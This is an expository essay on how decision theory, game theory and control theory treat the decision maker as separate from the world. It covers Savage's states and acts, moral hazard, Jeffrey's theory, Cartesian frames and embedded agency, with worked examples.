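# The separation of decision maker and world in decision theory, game theory and control theory

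## What does it mean for a decision maker to stand outside the model?

Decision theory, game theory and control theory are mathematical approaches to choice. Decision theory studies how one person chooses without knowing all the facts. Game theory studies choices by several people, where the result for each depends on what the others do. Control theory studies how to regulate machines and processes, from room heating to aircraft. In the standard models of all three, the decision maker stands outside the system that the model describes and interacts with it only through a fixed set of choices and observations. Writers on artificial agents call this arrangement Cartesian, after René Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances, so the assumption can be called "Cartesian separation".

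A small problem is enough to show it. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, describes a traveller with an appointment to keep. If she walks, she will arrive a little late. The bus will get her there early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic, and she has to buy a ticket. Bradley gives each outcome a score:

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | very late, pays for a ticket (−2) | early, pays for a ticket (1) |
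| Walk | a little late, no ticket (−1) | a little late, no ticket (−1) |

The traveller chooses the row but not the column, which depends on the traffic. The scores are utilities, numbers for how good she considers each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, each weighted by the probability of its column. This calculation assigns probabilities to the columns but not to the rows. The standard advice is to choose the row with the highest expected utility. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5 and walking has −1, so she should take the bus. If the probability of heavy traffic is p, the bus has an expected utility of 1 − 3p, so walking is better once p exceeds two-thirds.

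### The same table in three fields

The modern form of the table goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage and *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972). *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) lists the four parts of Savage's system: a set of states of the world, a set of consequences, a set of acts, and a preference relation over the acts. A state is a full description of whatever is uncertain. A consequence, or outcome, is what the decision maker ends up with and cares about. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state.

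Savage's own example, which Jeffrey retells in *Savage's Omelet* (online 2022), has a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. In the version in *Decision Theory, Lecture 1*, a handout for a summer school in Munich, breaking the last egg into the same bowl gives six eggs and one dirty dish if the egg is good, and no eggs and one dirty dish if it is rotten. Breaking it into a new bowl gives six eggs or five, and two dirty dishes either way. Each act is a whole row of the table, a package of what would happen in every case. (What a person's preferences among such packages must be like is the business of Savage's axioms.)

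In a game, the columns belong to somebody else. A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects sit in separate rooms, and each can stay silent or confess. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the suspect who picks the row, and higher is better:

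| | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Confess | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best reply is a choice that gives a player the highest expected payoff, given what the others do or what she believes they will do. Here confessing is the best reply to either column, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. The only equilibrium here is for both players to confess, although they would both do better if both kept quiet. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player plays every move with probability one-third.

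In a repeated game, the same players meet many times, and each can base today's move on what happened before. A strategy is a complete rule that gives a move for every possible history, such as "stay silent until the other confesses, then always confess". The table becomes enormous, but it still has one rule per row. Unlike the traveller, each player appears in two tables, because she chooses freely among the rows of her own table and her strategy is also a column in her opponent's.

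Control theory calls the decision maker the controller and the world the plant. The plant is the system to be regulated, and the controller is the device that observes it and sends it inputs. *Open Dynamical Systems and their Control* (Willems, 1998) distinguishes control from fields such as signal processing by how the input arises. The input in signal processing can be a signal that simply arrives, whereas in control a mechanism usually selects it by observing how the system's outputs develop, which is called feedback.

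Take a chemical reactor whose temperature drifts away from its target, so that the gap x grows by a fifth every minute. With an input u from the controller, the gap follows the rule x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t). Left alone, a gap of 10 degrees becomes 12 and then 14.4. A controller that measures the gap and applies u(t) = −0.7 x(t) turns the rule into x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t), and the gap shrinks from 10 to 5 to 2.5. Each possible controller is a row. Each column is a plant with a starting gap and a history of outside disturbances, and each cell holds a trajectory, the course of the temperature over time. The controller itself is a piece of hardware bolted to the reactor. It is the engineer, choosing between 0.7 and some other number, who stands where the traveller stood. (Willems himself prefers a description of control that does not begin with inputs and outputs.)

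### A function of two arguments

In each of these models, a function A × E → W takes a choice from a set A and a circumstance from a set E to a result in a set W. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) studies functions of this form in their own right. It defines a Cartesian frame over W as a triple (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets, finite or infinite, and · is a function that takes each pair (a, e) to an element a · e of W. A contains the acts open to the agent, and E contains the possible states of the environment, which can include other people's choices. W is usually a set of possible worlds, though it can be a set of utilities.

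A frame contains less than a full decision problem. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver can take the seaside road, which is worth 1 to her in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sunshine, or the highway, which is worth 5 in any weather. If she discovers a country road worth 6 in any weather, her frame gains a row. The frame doesn't include the probability of rain or a rule for choosing a road. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability to later work and use an agent who can freely choose among the rows as their basic building block.

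The formalism adds to an ordinary table a way to move the boundary between agent and environment. Suppose that one team member's move x, a teammate's move y and the opponents' play z together fix a result f(x, y, z). One frame treats the whole team as the agent, with pairs (x, y) as rows and z as columns. Another treats only the first player as the agent, with x as rows and pairs (y, z) as columns. Both frames use the same function f. Garrabrant and colleagues call the step from the larger agent to the smaller one "externalizing", because it moves some of the agent's choices into the environment. They have a matching operation, "committing", for an agent who gives up some of her rows.

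Cartesian frames can also represent observation. In Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), an agent who must decide whether to carry an umbrella without seeing the weather has two options. An agent who can look outside first has four, because it can also carry the umbrella only if it rains or only if it is sunny. Each option is a row of the table, so observation adds rows. Swapping A and E turns the table on its side and gives another Cartesian frame, so the mathematics does not mark either side as the one that thinks. Treating A as a person and E as traffic is an interpretation added to the function.

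### Where the word comes from

Garrabrant and colleagues call their frames Cartesian because each frame formally separates the agent from the environment. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties in describing an agent that is part of its own world, gives the fullest account of the contrast between such an agent and a separated one. They call the separated agent "dualistic" and illustrate the term with two characters.

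Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in it. Emmy, by contrast, is inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, and the world can alter her. AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical counterpart of Alexei. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

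The term "Cartesian" was already in use for this picture. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) applied the phrase "Cartesian dualist perspective" to agents that interact with an environment but are otherwise separate from it, citing 2012 work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. An online reference entry by Pace and Noosphere89, also titled *Embedded Agency*, treats "Cartesian or dualistic boundaries" as one idea. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still calls AIXI "a Cartesian dualist".

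Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* and the paper *Cartesian Frames* treat the function A × E → W differently. In *Embedded Agency*, Emmy has no such function, because she ends up taking only one action, and which action she takes is another fact about her environment. An onlooker can write her problem down as a table, but Demski and Garrabrant answer that the onlooker has then already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and that making this division is most of the difficulty. *Cartesian Frames* keeps the function but treats a frame as one of many ways to carve up the world, and leaves open whether any particular carving is a good one.

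### Six things that "outside" can mean

The traveller is outside her table in more than one sense. The simplest is that her choice does not affect which column she ends up in, since taking the bus does not change the traffic. Bradley notes that Savage requires states to be causally independent of the act, so the same probabilities apply to every row. A student deciding whether to study breaks this condition if she labels the columns "pass" and "fail". In either column she is better off not having studied, because studying is a nuisance, but studying makes her more likely to pass.

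The table also cannot represent any beliefs she has about what she will choose. It assigns probabilities to the traffic but not to her taking the bus. Someone who has caught the same bus every morning for ten years surely has a belief about whether she will catch it tomorrow, and she may have that belief without influencing the traffic.

The model also leaves out the decision maker's thinking. The calculation takes no time in the model and needs no brain or machine to carry it out. In reality, even a quick comparison of two rows takes some time, and the traveller might miss the bus while making it. For chess, the table of complete strategies is so large that no physical computer could write it down.

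A game table also assumes that its rules are enforced. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two suspects cannot leave their rooms or renegotiate the sentences, and they receive exactly the payoffs listed. Someone has to enforce these conditions, presumably a prosecutor with a budget and career interests, but the table does not include the prosecutor as a player.

A decision maker can also stand outside the model in the sense that the system does not anticipate her. In Newcomb's problem, she may take an opaque box alone or together with a second box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the opaque box only if it expected her to leave the second box behind. Garrabrant and colleagues use this as an example of an ordinary decision table, with her two options as rows and the two possible contents of the opaque box as columns. Her choice cannot now change what is in the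 box, so the columns are causally independent of the rows, as Savage asks, but they still depend on what the predictor foresaw about her. Demski and Garrabrant give a more everyday example, in which a would-be security guard is interviewed by an excellent judge of character who will not hire anyone who would steal.

Finally, a decision maker outside the model measures exactly and uses no resources to measure or remember. The reactor's controller reads the exact temperature gap every minute, indefinitely. Willems mentions that real controllers usually face practical constraints, including some on energy, but sets these aside to allow any linear controller whose laws do not change over time and which leaves the outside disturbances free. The assumption of exact measurement can fail even when nothing in the environment is predicting the controller, as with a thermostat that has a coarse sensor.

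These cases suggest that the assumptions can fail one at a time. The student's columns depend on what the student does, but nobody is predicting anything. The commuter has beliefs about her own choice and faces ordinary traffic. Demski and Garrabrant, however, give reasons to expect the assumptions to fail together. In their account, an embedded agent has no well-defined input or output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts like those around it. They call these four features "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself because it has parts, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which would make it unclear where the agent's outputs stop.

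That view attributes all of these problems to the chooser being a physical thing in the world, but this can't fully explain them, since a disembodied student with the same table would make the same mistake. For the other problems, it is an open question whether there is one underlying assumption or several that look alike when put in a table. The evidence is in how each field ran into difficulty and what had to change to resolve it.

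## What must states, acts and outcomes be for Savage's theory to work?

Savage wanted to derive a person's beliefs and values from her choices. In the traveller's table, somebody had to supply the probability of heavy traffic and the score for arriving late. In Savage's theory, the person only compares acts, and if her comparisons are consistent enough, they determine both the probabilities and the scores. The derivation requires her to compare a great many acts, which strictly limits what can count as a state or an outcome.

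### How choices reveal probabilities

Savage counts every function from the set S of states to the set C of outcomes as an act, whether or not anyone could carry it out. He proved that a person whose preferences satisfy his postulates has exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u that is fixed except for its zero point and its unit, such that she always prefers the act f with the higher value of

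U(f) = Σ P(s) u(f(s)).

The sum is over the states. (Savage's postulates require infinitely many states, so strictly it is over groups of states in which f has the same outcome.) P(s) is the same for every act f, which is how the formula represents act-state independence.

The most disputed postulate is the sure-thing principle, under which a person choosing between two acts should ignore the states where both have the same outcome. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, describes a case from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in an unknown mix. Bet A pays $100 on red, and bet B pays $100 on green. Bet C pays $100 on red or blue, and bet D pays $100 on green or blue. A and B both pay nothing on blue, and C and D both pay $100 on it, so blue should be ignored in each choice, and anyone who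 prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Many people instead prefer A to B and D to C, because they know how many balls win in A and D.

*Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) explains that Savage's proof has two stages. The first derives probabilities from preferences. Suppose someone can choose between a holiday if it rains tomorrow and the same holiday if the trains are on strike. If she picks rain, she considers rain more probable. By comparing finer and finer events in this way, Savage turns the ranking into numbers. The second stage derives utilities, on a scale where some excellent outcome has utility 1 and some dreadful one has utility 0. Another outcome has utility 0.6 if she is indifferent between having it for certain and having a 0.6 chance of the excellent outcome and a 0.4 chance of the dreadful one. Having an outcome for certain means having a constant act,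 which gives that outcome in every state. Savage tacitly assumes that there is a constant act for every outcome.

### A single decision for a whole life

A state is supposed to include everything relevant, and for a real person almost anything might be relevant. Savage dealt with this by imagining an idealised case in which a person makes only one decision in her life, how to live, and could in principle make it once and for all (quoted in Modica 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). He found the idea stimulating but "highly unrealistic".

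Savage called the setting of an ordinary decision a small world. A small world is made from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between states. In the omelette problem, the state "the sixth egg is good" includes every way the world could be in which the egg is good, whatever the weather or the price of butter. The outcomes are coarse too. A six-egg omelette may lead to a happy breakfast or to a quarrel, so in the larger world it is an act whose consequences depend on the state.

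Savage hoped that a well-chosen small world would reproduce the grand decision in miniature, but he had no test for this. A small world can satisfy all his postulates and still give probabilities that disagree with those of the grand world. He admitted that nobody could check whether the two agree without taking the grand world "much too seriously". Modica concludes that isolated decisions are the proper subject and that we need not treat them as pieces of a grand one.

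The idealisation also helps to separate the chooser from the world. Someone who decides once how to live includes all her later choices in her act, so none of them has to appear among the states. In a small world, the act leaves out some later choices. What the traveller will do after her appointment is then part of the background to her choice of the bus, just as the traffic is.

### Paying for protection

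A small world can also go wrong in a simpler way, if its states depend on the act, like the student's "pass" and "fail". In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a driver parks her car and a man offers to "protect" it for $10. A new windshield would cost $400. She draws up a table of her losses:

| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $410 | $10 |
| Don't pay | $400 | $0 |

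Not paying is $10 cheaper in both columns. An act that is better in every state is called dominant, and it has the higher expected utility in Savage's formula whatever the probabilities. So by this formula the driver should keep her $10. This is plainly bad advice, because the man breaks the windshields himself. If the chance of breakage is 0.02 when she pays and 0.9 when she doesn't, paying has an expected loss of 10 + 0.02 × 400 = $18, and not paying has an expected loss of 0.9 × 400 = $360.

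The mistake is to use the same probability of breakage for both rows. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) quotes Joyce's view that Savage's framework makes sense only when the probabilities of the states are independent of the act chosen. One remedy is to let these probabilities vary with the act, as Richard Jeffrey's rival theory does. *Evidential Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) counts this among the advantages of Jeffrey's theory over Savage's. The other remedy is to keep Savage's formula and change the states.

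### States that list what every action would do

The economist Kenneth Arrow defined a state as a description complete enough to tell anyone who knew it the consequences of every action. "Windshield broken" is not a state in this sense, because it leaves open what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, applies Arrow's definition literally, starting from a set A of basic actions and a set C of outcomes and defining a state as a function from A to C. The set of all such functions, C^A, is the canonical state space. Schipper traces the idea to a 1970s discussion by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who credited it to Jeffrey. David Schmeidler and Peter Wakker used it in economics in 1987.

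The driver has two actions and four possible losses, which makes 4² = 16 functions. Most of them are absurd, since she cannot pay the man and lose nothing. Karni drops any state that gives an action an outcome it could not have, and four are left:

| | Intact either way | Intact only if she pays | Intact only if she doesn't pay | Broken either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $10 | $10 | $410 | $410 |
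| Don't pay | $0 | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.02 |

Paying is now $390 cheaper in the second column, so neither act dominates. The expected losses are still $18 and $360, but the same probabilities now apply to both rows, because the columns describe what the man is disposed to do and paying him does not change that.

The driver could not know all the probabilities in the bottom row of the table, because the two chances of breakage fix only the sums of certain columns. She could just as well assign 0.098, 0.882, 0.002 and 0.018, and both expected losses would be the same. She also will not learn afterwards which column she was in. If she pays and the windshield survives, she cannot tell whether it would have survived anyway. Karni compares her to a patient who has surgery at one hospital and never finds out how the same operation would have gone at another. Each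 state lists what would happen under mutually exclusive actions, so no observation can fully resolve the uncertainty.

The canonical space also reveals assumptions built into a shorter list of states. Savage's omelette problem assumes that the egg's condition is the same whether the cook breaks it into the bowl or a saucer. Karni's version adds two states in which it differs, and the cook must judge whether they are possible. Schipper does the same for Ellsberg's urn, where four bets and two prizes give 16 states instead of the usual three. Suppose a participant considers the colours equally common but suspects that there is one extra brown ball, on which A and D pay and B and C do not. The four bets are then worth about $34, $33, $66 and $67, so choosing A over B and D over C maximises expected utility. An experimenter can't conclude from those choices that the participant has broken the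 sure-thing principle without knowing which states the participant had in mind.

### Acts that contradict the states

Savage's derivation needs preferences over all functions from states to outcomes. Once each state lists what every action would do, many of these functions make no sense. Schipper's example is a choice between owning a firm and not owning it, where either can leave the decision maker with $100 or nothing:

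| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own the firm | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Don't own it | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

There are four states and two outcomes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 acts. One of them gives $100 in every state, including s4, which is defined as the state in which no available action brings in $100. Schipper calls an act coherent if, in each state, it gives an outcome that some action would produce there. A coherent act must give $100 in s1 and nothing in s4, so its outcome can vary only in s2 and s3. Only four of the 16 acts are coherent: owning the firm, not owning it, and two contracts that make ownership depend on the state.

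Every constant act is incoherent, because whatever outcome it assigns, the canonical space includes a state in which all the actions lead to something else. Adding an action that could produce $100 in s4 doesn't help, because the state space then grows to include a state in which none of the actions, including the new one, produces $100. With three actions there are eight states and 256 acts, of which 64 are coherent, still a quarter.

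Schipper considers three responses and finds none satisfactory. The analyst can keep only the states in which every outcome is available, here s2 and s3. All acts are then coherent, but the analyst has assumed, without evidence from the decision maker's behaviour, that she gives no weight to s1 and s4. The analyst can instead keep all the states and ask only about coherent acts, but this leaves fewer choices to learn from, and none of them gives any information about the probability of a state with only one possible outcome.

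A state in which every act has the same outcome doesn't affect how expected utility ranks the acts, but it can affect the choice of someone who is unsure of the probabilities and judges each act by its worst expected value. In Schipper's example, act a yields $132, $0 or −$36 in three states, act b yields $36, $60 or −$36, and the decision maker considers two sets of probabilities, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The worst expected values are $24 for a and $20 for b, so she picks a. If the analyst deletes the third state, where both acts lose $36, and rescales the probabilities, the worst expected values become $44 for a and $48 for b, so she picks b.

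The remaining response is to allow incoherent acts. People do sign contracts that contradict themselves, but it is less clear how an experimenter could offer someone a choice between two such contracts, or what the person's choice would mean.

### Outcomes that are worth the same everywhere

Constant acts were a problem long before anyone listed them in a canonical space. Gaifman and Liu point out that the constant act "six-egg omelette" has to produce a good six-egg omelette even from five good eggs and a rotten one. The same difficulty arises in Savage's other well-known example, in which a woman can buy a tennis racquet or a bathing suit for a picnic but does not know whether it will be near a court or near water. Savage would not count owning the racquet as an outcome, since its value depends on the location. He wanted outcomes such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach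 with a useless new racquet. Bradley lists as a further condition of the theory that the desirability of an outcome must not depend on the state in which it occurs. But the more of the situation an outcome includes, the harder it is to imagine that outcome in any other state.

The game theorist Robert Aumann put such objections to Savage directly in his *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Schipper quotes one of his nonsensical acts: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise." Karni describes a more serious case from the letter. A man's wife needs a dangerous operation, which he believes she has an even chance of surviving. Someone offers him a choice between winning $100 if she survives and winning $100 on the toss of a coin. He may well prefer to bet on her survival, because the money would be worth little to him without her. If $100 is worth twice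 as much to him when she lives, he bets exactly like a man who values money equally in both cases and puts her chances at two-thirds, so an observer who sees only his bets cannot tell which of the two probabilities he believes.

Savage conceded that the difficulty was serious but defended his framework, hoping to fit many problems into it with some "pushing, pulling, and departure from common sense". He was willing to say that he would not mind being hanged so long as it did not damage his health or reputation. In the husband's case, he could imagine that "the lady dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". Karni finds it far-fetched that people reason like this when making decisions.

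Karni's own solution is to reinterpret the impossible act as a new treatment that would save the wife in circumstances where she would die under the existing ones. The husband can at least imagine such a treatment, so he can compare his two bets supposing that she lives in any case. If he thinks the operation has an even chance, he will be indifferent between them. But if the imaginary treatment replaces the operation, the bet on the operation can't be settled. Karni accepts that the observer must then ask the husband what he would do. This falls short of the aim of Savage's programme, but Savage himself regarded it as an acceptable compromise.

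Gaifman and Liu instead reduce the number of constant acts the theory needs to two, a better one c₁ and a worse one c₀. For any act f that lies between them, they find an event E such that the person is indifferent between f and a bet that gives c₁ if E happens and c₀ if it doesn't. The utility of f is the probability of E. Suppose the cook considers a good egg and a rotten one equally likely, and is indifferent between "six-egg omelette if the egg is good, c₀ if it is rotten" and a bet that gives c₁ with probability 0.3 and c₀ otherwise. Then the omelette has utility 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 in the state where it can exist, and the cook never has to imagine a six-egg omelette made with a rotten egg. This version of the theory covers only acts with finitely many outcomes, which is hardly a loss for a theory of human decisions.

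Schipper's full canonical space allows no constant acts, so even a requirement of two is too many. The natural way to supply them is with money from outside the problem. In Karni's example of a horse race, the states describe only which horse wins. The payoffs of a bet are not results of the race itself, so a bookmaker can offer any pattern of payoffs, including the same sum in every state. Similarly, a homeowner facing a hurricane can buy insurance as well as board up the windows. Adding money in this way removes the incoherence, but it works only if the money is worth the same in every state, which is not true for Aumann's husband.

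### When the chooser can influence the state

Insurers and economists call the problem of act-dependent states moral hazard. Suppose the driver's insurer notices that windshields like hers break 2 per cent of the time and charges her a little over $8 for full cover. Once insured, she has no reason to pay the man in the street, and the expected claim rises to $360.

The economist Jacques Drèze built a theory of individual choice around it. Drèze dates the idea to his doctoral dissertation of 1958, and published the complete model in 1987. The decision maker chooses a bet, which an observer can see, and also a strategy that influences the state, which the observer cannot see. For each bet she picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. In the simple form that Baccelli studies, the value of a bet f is

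V(f) = max Σ P(s) u(f(s)),

where the maximum is over the set of probability distributions that she can bring about. If the set has only one member, this is Savage's formula.

Baccelli imagines a manager who can recommend a colleague's employee for promotion, or advise against it, and so move the probability of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose she values money in proportion to the amount. A bet that pays $100 if the employee is promoted is worth $75 to her, because she will recommend the promotion. A bet that pays $100 if the employee isn't promoted is also worth $75, because she will advise against the promotion. No single probability gives both values, since under Savage's formula they would have to add up to $100.

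A coin toss now decides which of the two bets she holds. If she sees the result before she speaks to her colleague, she knows what to recommend, and the arrangement is worth $75. If the coin is tossed after the decision on the promotion, she has an even chance of $100 whatever she said, which is worth $50. In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Aumann published a variant of Savage's theory with an axiom that people do not care about this timing. *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, an article by Drèze, weakens the axiom to require only that the decision maker never strictly prefers the later toss. This change leads to a maximum over a set of probabilities.

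Drèze also saw a use for the driver's kind of influence. An observer of Aumann's husband learns only the product of a probability and a utility, and needs some way to vary one of them separately. A person who can change the probabilities herself makes this possible, because the effort she puts into bringing about a state shows how much she wants it. Drèze gives the example of a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores, who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks the mast. Taking on a crew makes a broken mast less likely, so choices about the crew help reveal how bad a broken mast would be. But a crew can't make a storm less likely. The method works fully only if a person can affect the probability of every state, so the sailor's case also needs outside information, such as a weather forecast.

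In Karni's framework in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, each action likewise has its own probabilities, but the observer can see the actions. The framework also includes the costs of actions, such as the driver's $10, which Drèze's original model leaves out.

Baccelli draws two conclusions from the simple model. First, Joyce's verdict is too strong if it covers every use of Savage's framework. An observer can describe the manager's bets as functions from states to payoffs, and her choices among them follow definite rules, even though they break some of Savage's. This does not justify the driver's first table, which was meant to give her advice. Second, contrary to Drèze and Karni, Baccelli argues that influence over the states is not in general enough to separate beliefs from utilities, at least for an observer who sees only bets.

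### What an observer can see

Neither of the driver's two tables has states that are both observable and independent of what she does. Everyone can see whether a windshield is broken, so an insurer can write a policy on it, but the driver influences it. She doesn't influence what the man would do if she refused to pay, but once she has paid him nobody can observe it, so no bet on it could be settled. *States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) discusses this conflict in general terms. States that resolve all uncertainty give the theory much of its power, but they can undermine the assumption that preferences are observable, on which the axioms rest. The paper therefore introduces contingencies, which may leave some uncertainty unresolved but are such that an observer could, at least in principle, watch people choose among functions from contingencies to outcomes. States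 and contingencies coincide in simple problems, but in harder ones the analyst has to give up either complete states or observable preferences. An earlier version, *States and Eventualities*, identifies another tacit assumption in Savage's theory, that the state doesn't depend on how the preferences are observed. For example, an experimenter who offers the driver a new bet is also part of her world, and the offer may change what she does about the man in the street.

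Satisfying all of Savage's axioms does not show that a person regards the states as independent of her acts. *Expected Utility in 3D* (Baccelli, 2021) discusses how such preferences also fit infinitely many representations in which the probabilities change with the act. For example, a bet that pays $0, $50 or $100 in three states is worth $50 to someone who considers the states equally likely, and also to someone who believes that accepting the bet makes the middle state certain. If the second person's beliefs also shift suitably for every other bet, the two will always make the same choices. An observer could find out which of them believes she can influence the states only by asking them or by watching what they do apart from betting.

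## Can a decision theory treat the agent's own acts as events she has beliefs about?

The driver in the windshield example expects to lose $18 if she pays the man in the street and $360 if she doesn't. To get this result from Savage's formula, she needed columns describing what the man would do in either case. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's alternative keeps the columns "broken" and "intact" but changes the status of the rows. In his book *The Logic of Decision* (1965), "I pay the man" is a proposition, which can be true or false, just like "the windshield breaks", and the driver can have a probability for each.

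### Acts, states and outcomes in one space

Joyce's article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* explains that Jeffrey drew on Ethan Bolker's mathematics to build his theory on a single algebra of propositions, a collection that contains the negation of each of its members and the "and" and "or" of any two. Acts, states and outcomes all belong to this algebra, and whoever applies the theory decides which propositions play which role. According to Bradley, the acts are the propositions the decision maker believes she can make true at will. Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* calls this a "naturalistic view of the decision-maker", because each point in the space of possibilities includes a choice of hers as well as a state of the rest of nature.

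One probability measure P covers the whole algebra. The desirability of a proposition A is the expected utility given that A is true:

des(A) = E(u | A) = Σ P(S | A) des(A & S).

The sum is over any set of states of which exactly one is true. Desirability measures how welcome the news of A would be, so it also applies to propositions that nobody can bring about. For example, the driver can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one.

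P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so the formula needs a probability for the act itself, an act credence. Suppose the driver thinks she is as likely to pay as not. Each cell shows a probability and what she loses:

| | Windshield broken | Windshield intact |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01, $410 | 0.49, $10 |
| Don't pay | 0.45, $400 | 0.05, $0 |

If she measures utility in dollars, the desirability of paying is −(0.01 × 410 + 0.49 × 10) / 0.5 = −18, and the same calculation gives −360 for not paying. If she is instead 90 per cent sure that she will pay, all four probabilities change, but the two desirabilities stay the same, provided that the chance of breakage given each act is fixed. Her credence that she will pay therefore doesn't affect how the acts compare, but it does affect the desirability of her situation as a whole, which is −189 if that credence is 50 per cent and about −52 if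 it is 90 per cent.

### How far preferences reveal probabilities

Jeffrey and Bolker, like Savage, wanted to derive probabilities and utilities from preferences. Their main axiom is averaging. If propositions X and Y can't both be true and a person prefers X to Y, she must rank "X or Y" between them. For example, a trip to the beach might be worth 8 to her in sunshine and −4 in rain. If she gives probability 0.3 to going in sunshine and 0.1 to going in rain, the desirability of going is (0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−4)) / 0.4 = 5. Other probabilities would give another number, but never one above 8 or below −4.

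A further axiom, impartiality, lets an observer compare probabilities. Suppose X and Y are both worth 0, Z is worth 10, and no two of them can be true together. Z has probability 0.2. If X also has probability 0.2, then "X or Z" is worth 5. If Y has probability 0.6, then "Y or Z" is worth only 2.5, because Z is the less likely way for it to be true. Someone indifferent between "X or Z" and "Y or Z" must therefore consider X and Y equally probable. Savage tested this with prizes that depend on arbitrary events, whereas here the person only compares pieces of news.

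Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms, together with a continuity condition and the requirement that every proposition can be split into smaller ones, always have a representation by probabilities and desirabilities. But they usually have infinitely many. On a scale where a certain truth is worth 0 and some chosen proposition is worth 1, Joyce gives the alternatives as

P′(X) = P(X) (1 + λ des(X)) and des′(X) = des(X) (1 + λ) / (1 + λ des(X)),

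for any λ within limits set by the best and worst desirabilities. Suppose someone cares only about tomorrow's weather. She considers sunshine and rain equally likely and values them at 1 and −1. With λ = 0.5, the formulas give a second person who gives sunshine a probability of 0.75 and values it at 1, but values rain at −3. Each of them ranks every proposition in the same order as the other, so no preference reveals which of them is the optimist about the weather.

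Savage's theorem, by contrast, yields exactly one probability function. Bradley suggests that this difference may explain why economists have mostly ignored Jeffrey's theory. One can restore uniqueness, for example by letting the person compare probabilities directly or by adding conditional propositions to the algebra. Jeffrey considered the lack of uniqueness an advantage, since he thought that most beliefs and desires are imprecise and that the uniqueness in other theories was spurious. In Aumann's example, the husband's bets fit more than one probability for his wife's survival, which gives Jeffrey some support.

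### Richness and austerity

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework suits an agent who regards herself as part of the physical world. They propose two tests for a framework, richness and austerity. A framework is rich if it can represent every proposition the agent can entertain, including "I will pick up the pen" and propositions about what she will believe later. It is austere if it includes only what she thinks is possible, so that she never has to rank things she is certain can't happen.

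Savage's framework assigns probabilities only to states, and "I choose this act" is not a state, so the agent cannot have a probability for her own choice. The framework also requires her to have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one in which a coin toss decides whether there is a nuclear attack. In an algebra of propositions, she can have a probability for her own choice and can leave out possibilities she rules out. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) uses such an algebra because its agent needs probabilities for what her acts will turn out to be, since she may come to distinguish finer versions of them as her values develop.

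One commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that nothing in Savage's mathematics stops an analyst from defining "state" and "act" broadly enough to include facts about the agent, and that Jeffrey and Bolker require her to have preferences over a more structured set of objects. This objection weakens the charge about richness more than the one about austerity, because with the broader definitions she must still rank every function from states to outcomes.

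Another reader describes a seven-day experiment. Each day the participant picks one of two envelopes and then forgets her choice. On the first day the experimenter puts $100 in one of them at random, and on every later day in the one she did not pick the day before. She has no way to randomise, so suppose she picks the same envelope every day. If each morning she thinks there is a one-half probability that the money is in envelope 1, she expects $350 from picking it all week, but she can win at most $100. If she decides that the money is usually in envelope 2 and always picks that, it will usually be in envelope 1. The reader concludes that "the money is in envelope 1 today" is not a proper proposition. The reply is that richness only requires the framework to include the beliefs she has, accurate or not. That is enough to describe her, but not to determine what she should believe.

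Austerity also makes it harder to talk about what would have happened otherwise. On a strict reading, an agent's model leaves out any act she is certain she won't take. The replies in the comments accept this, and treat many remarks such as "I should have picked the other room" as lessons for similar future choices.

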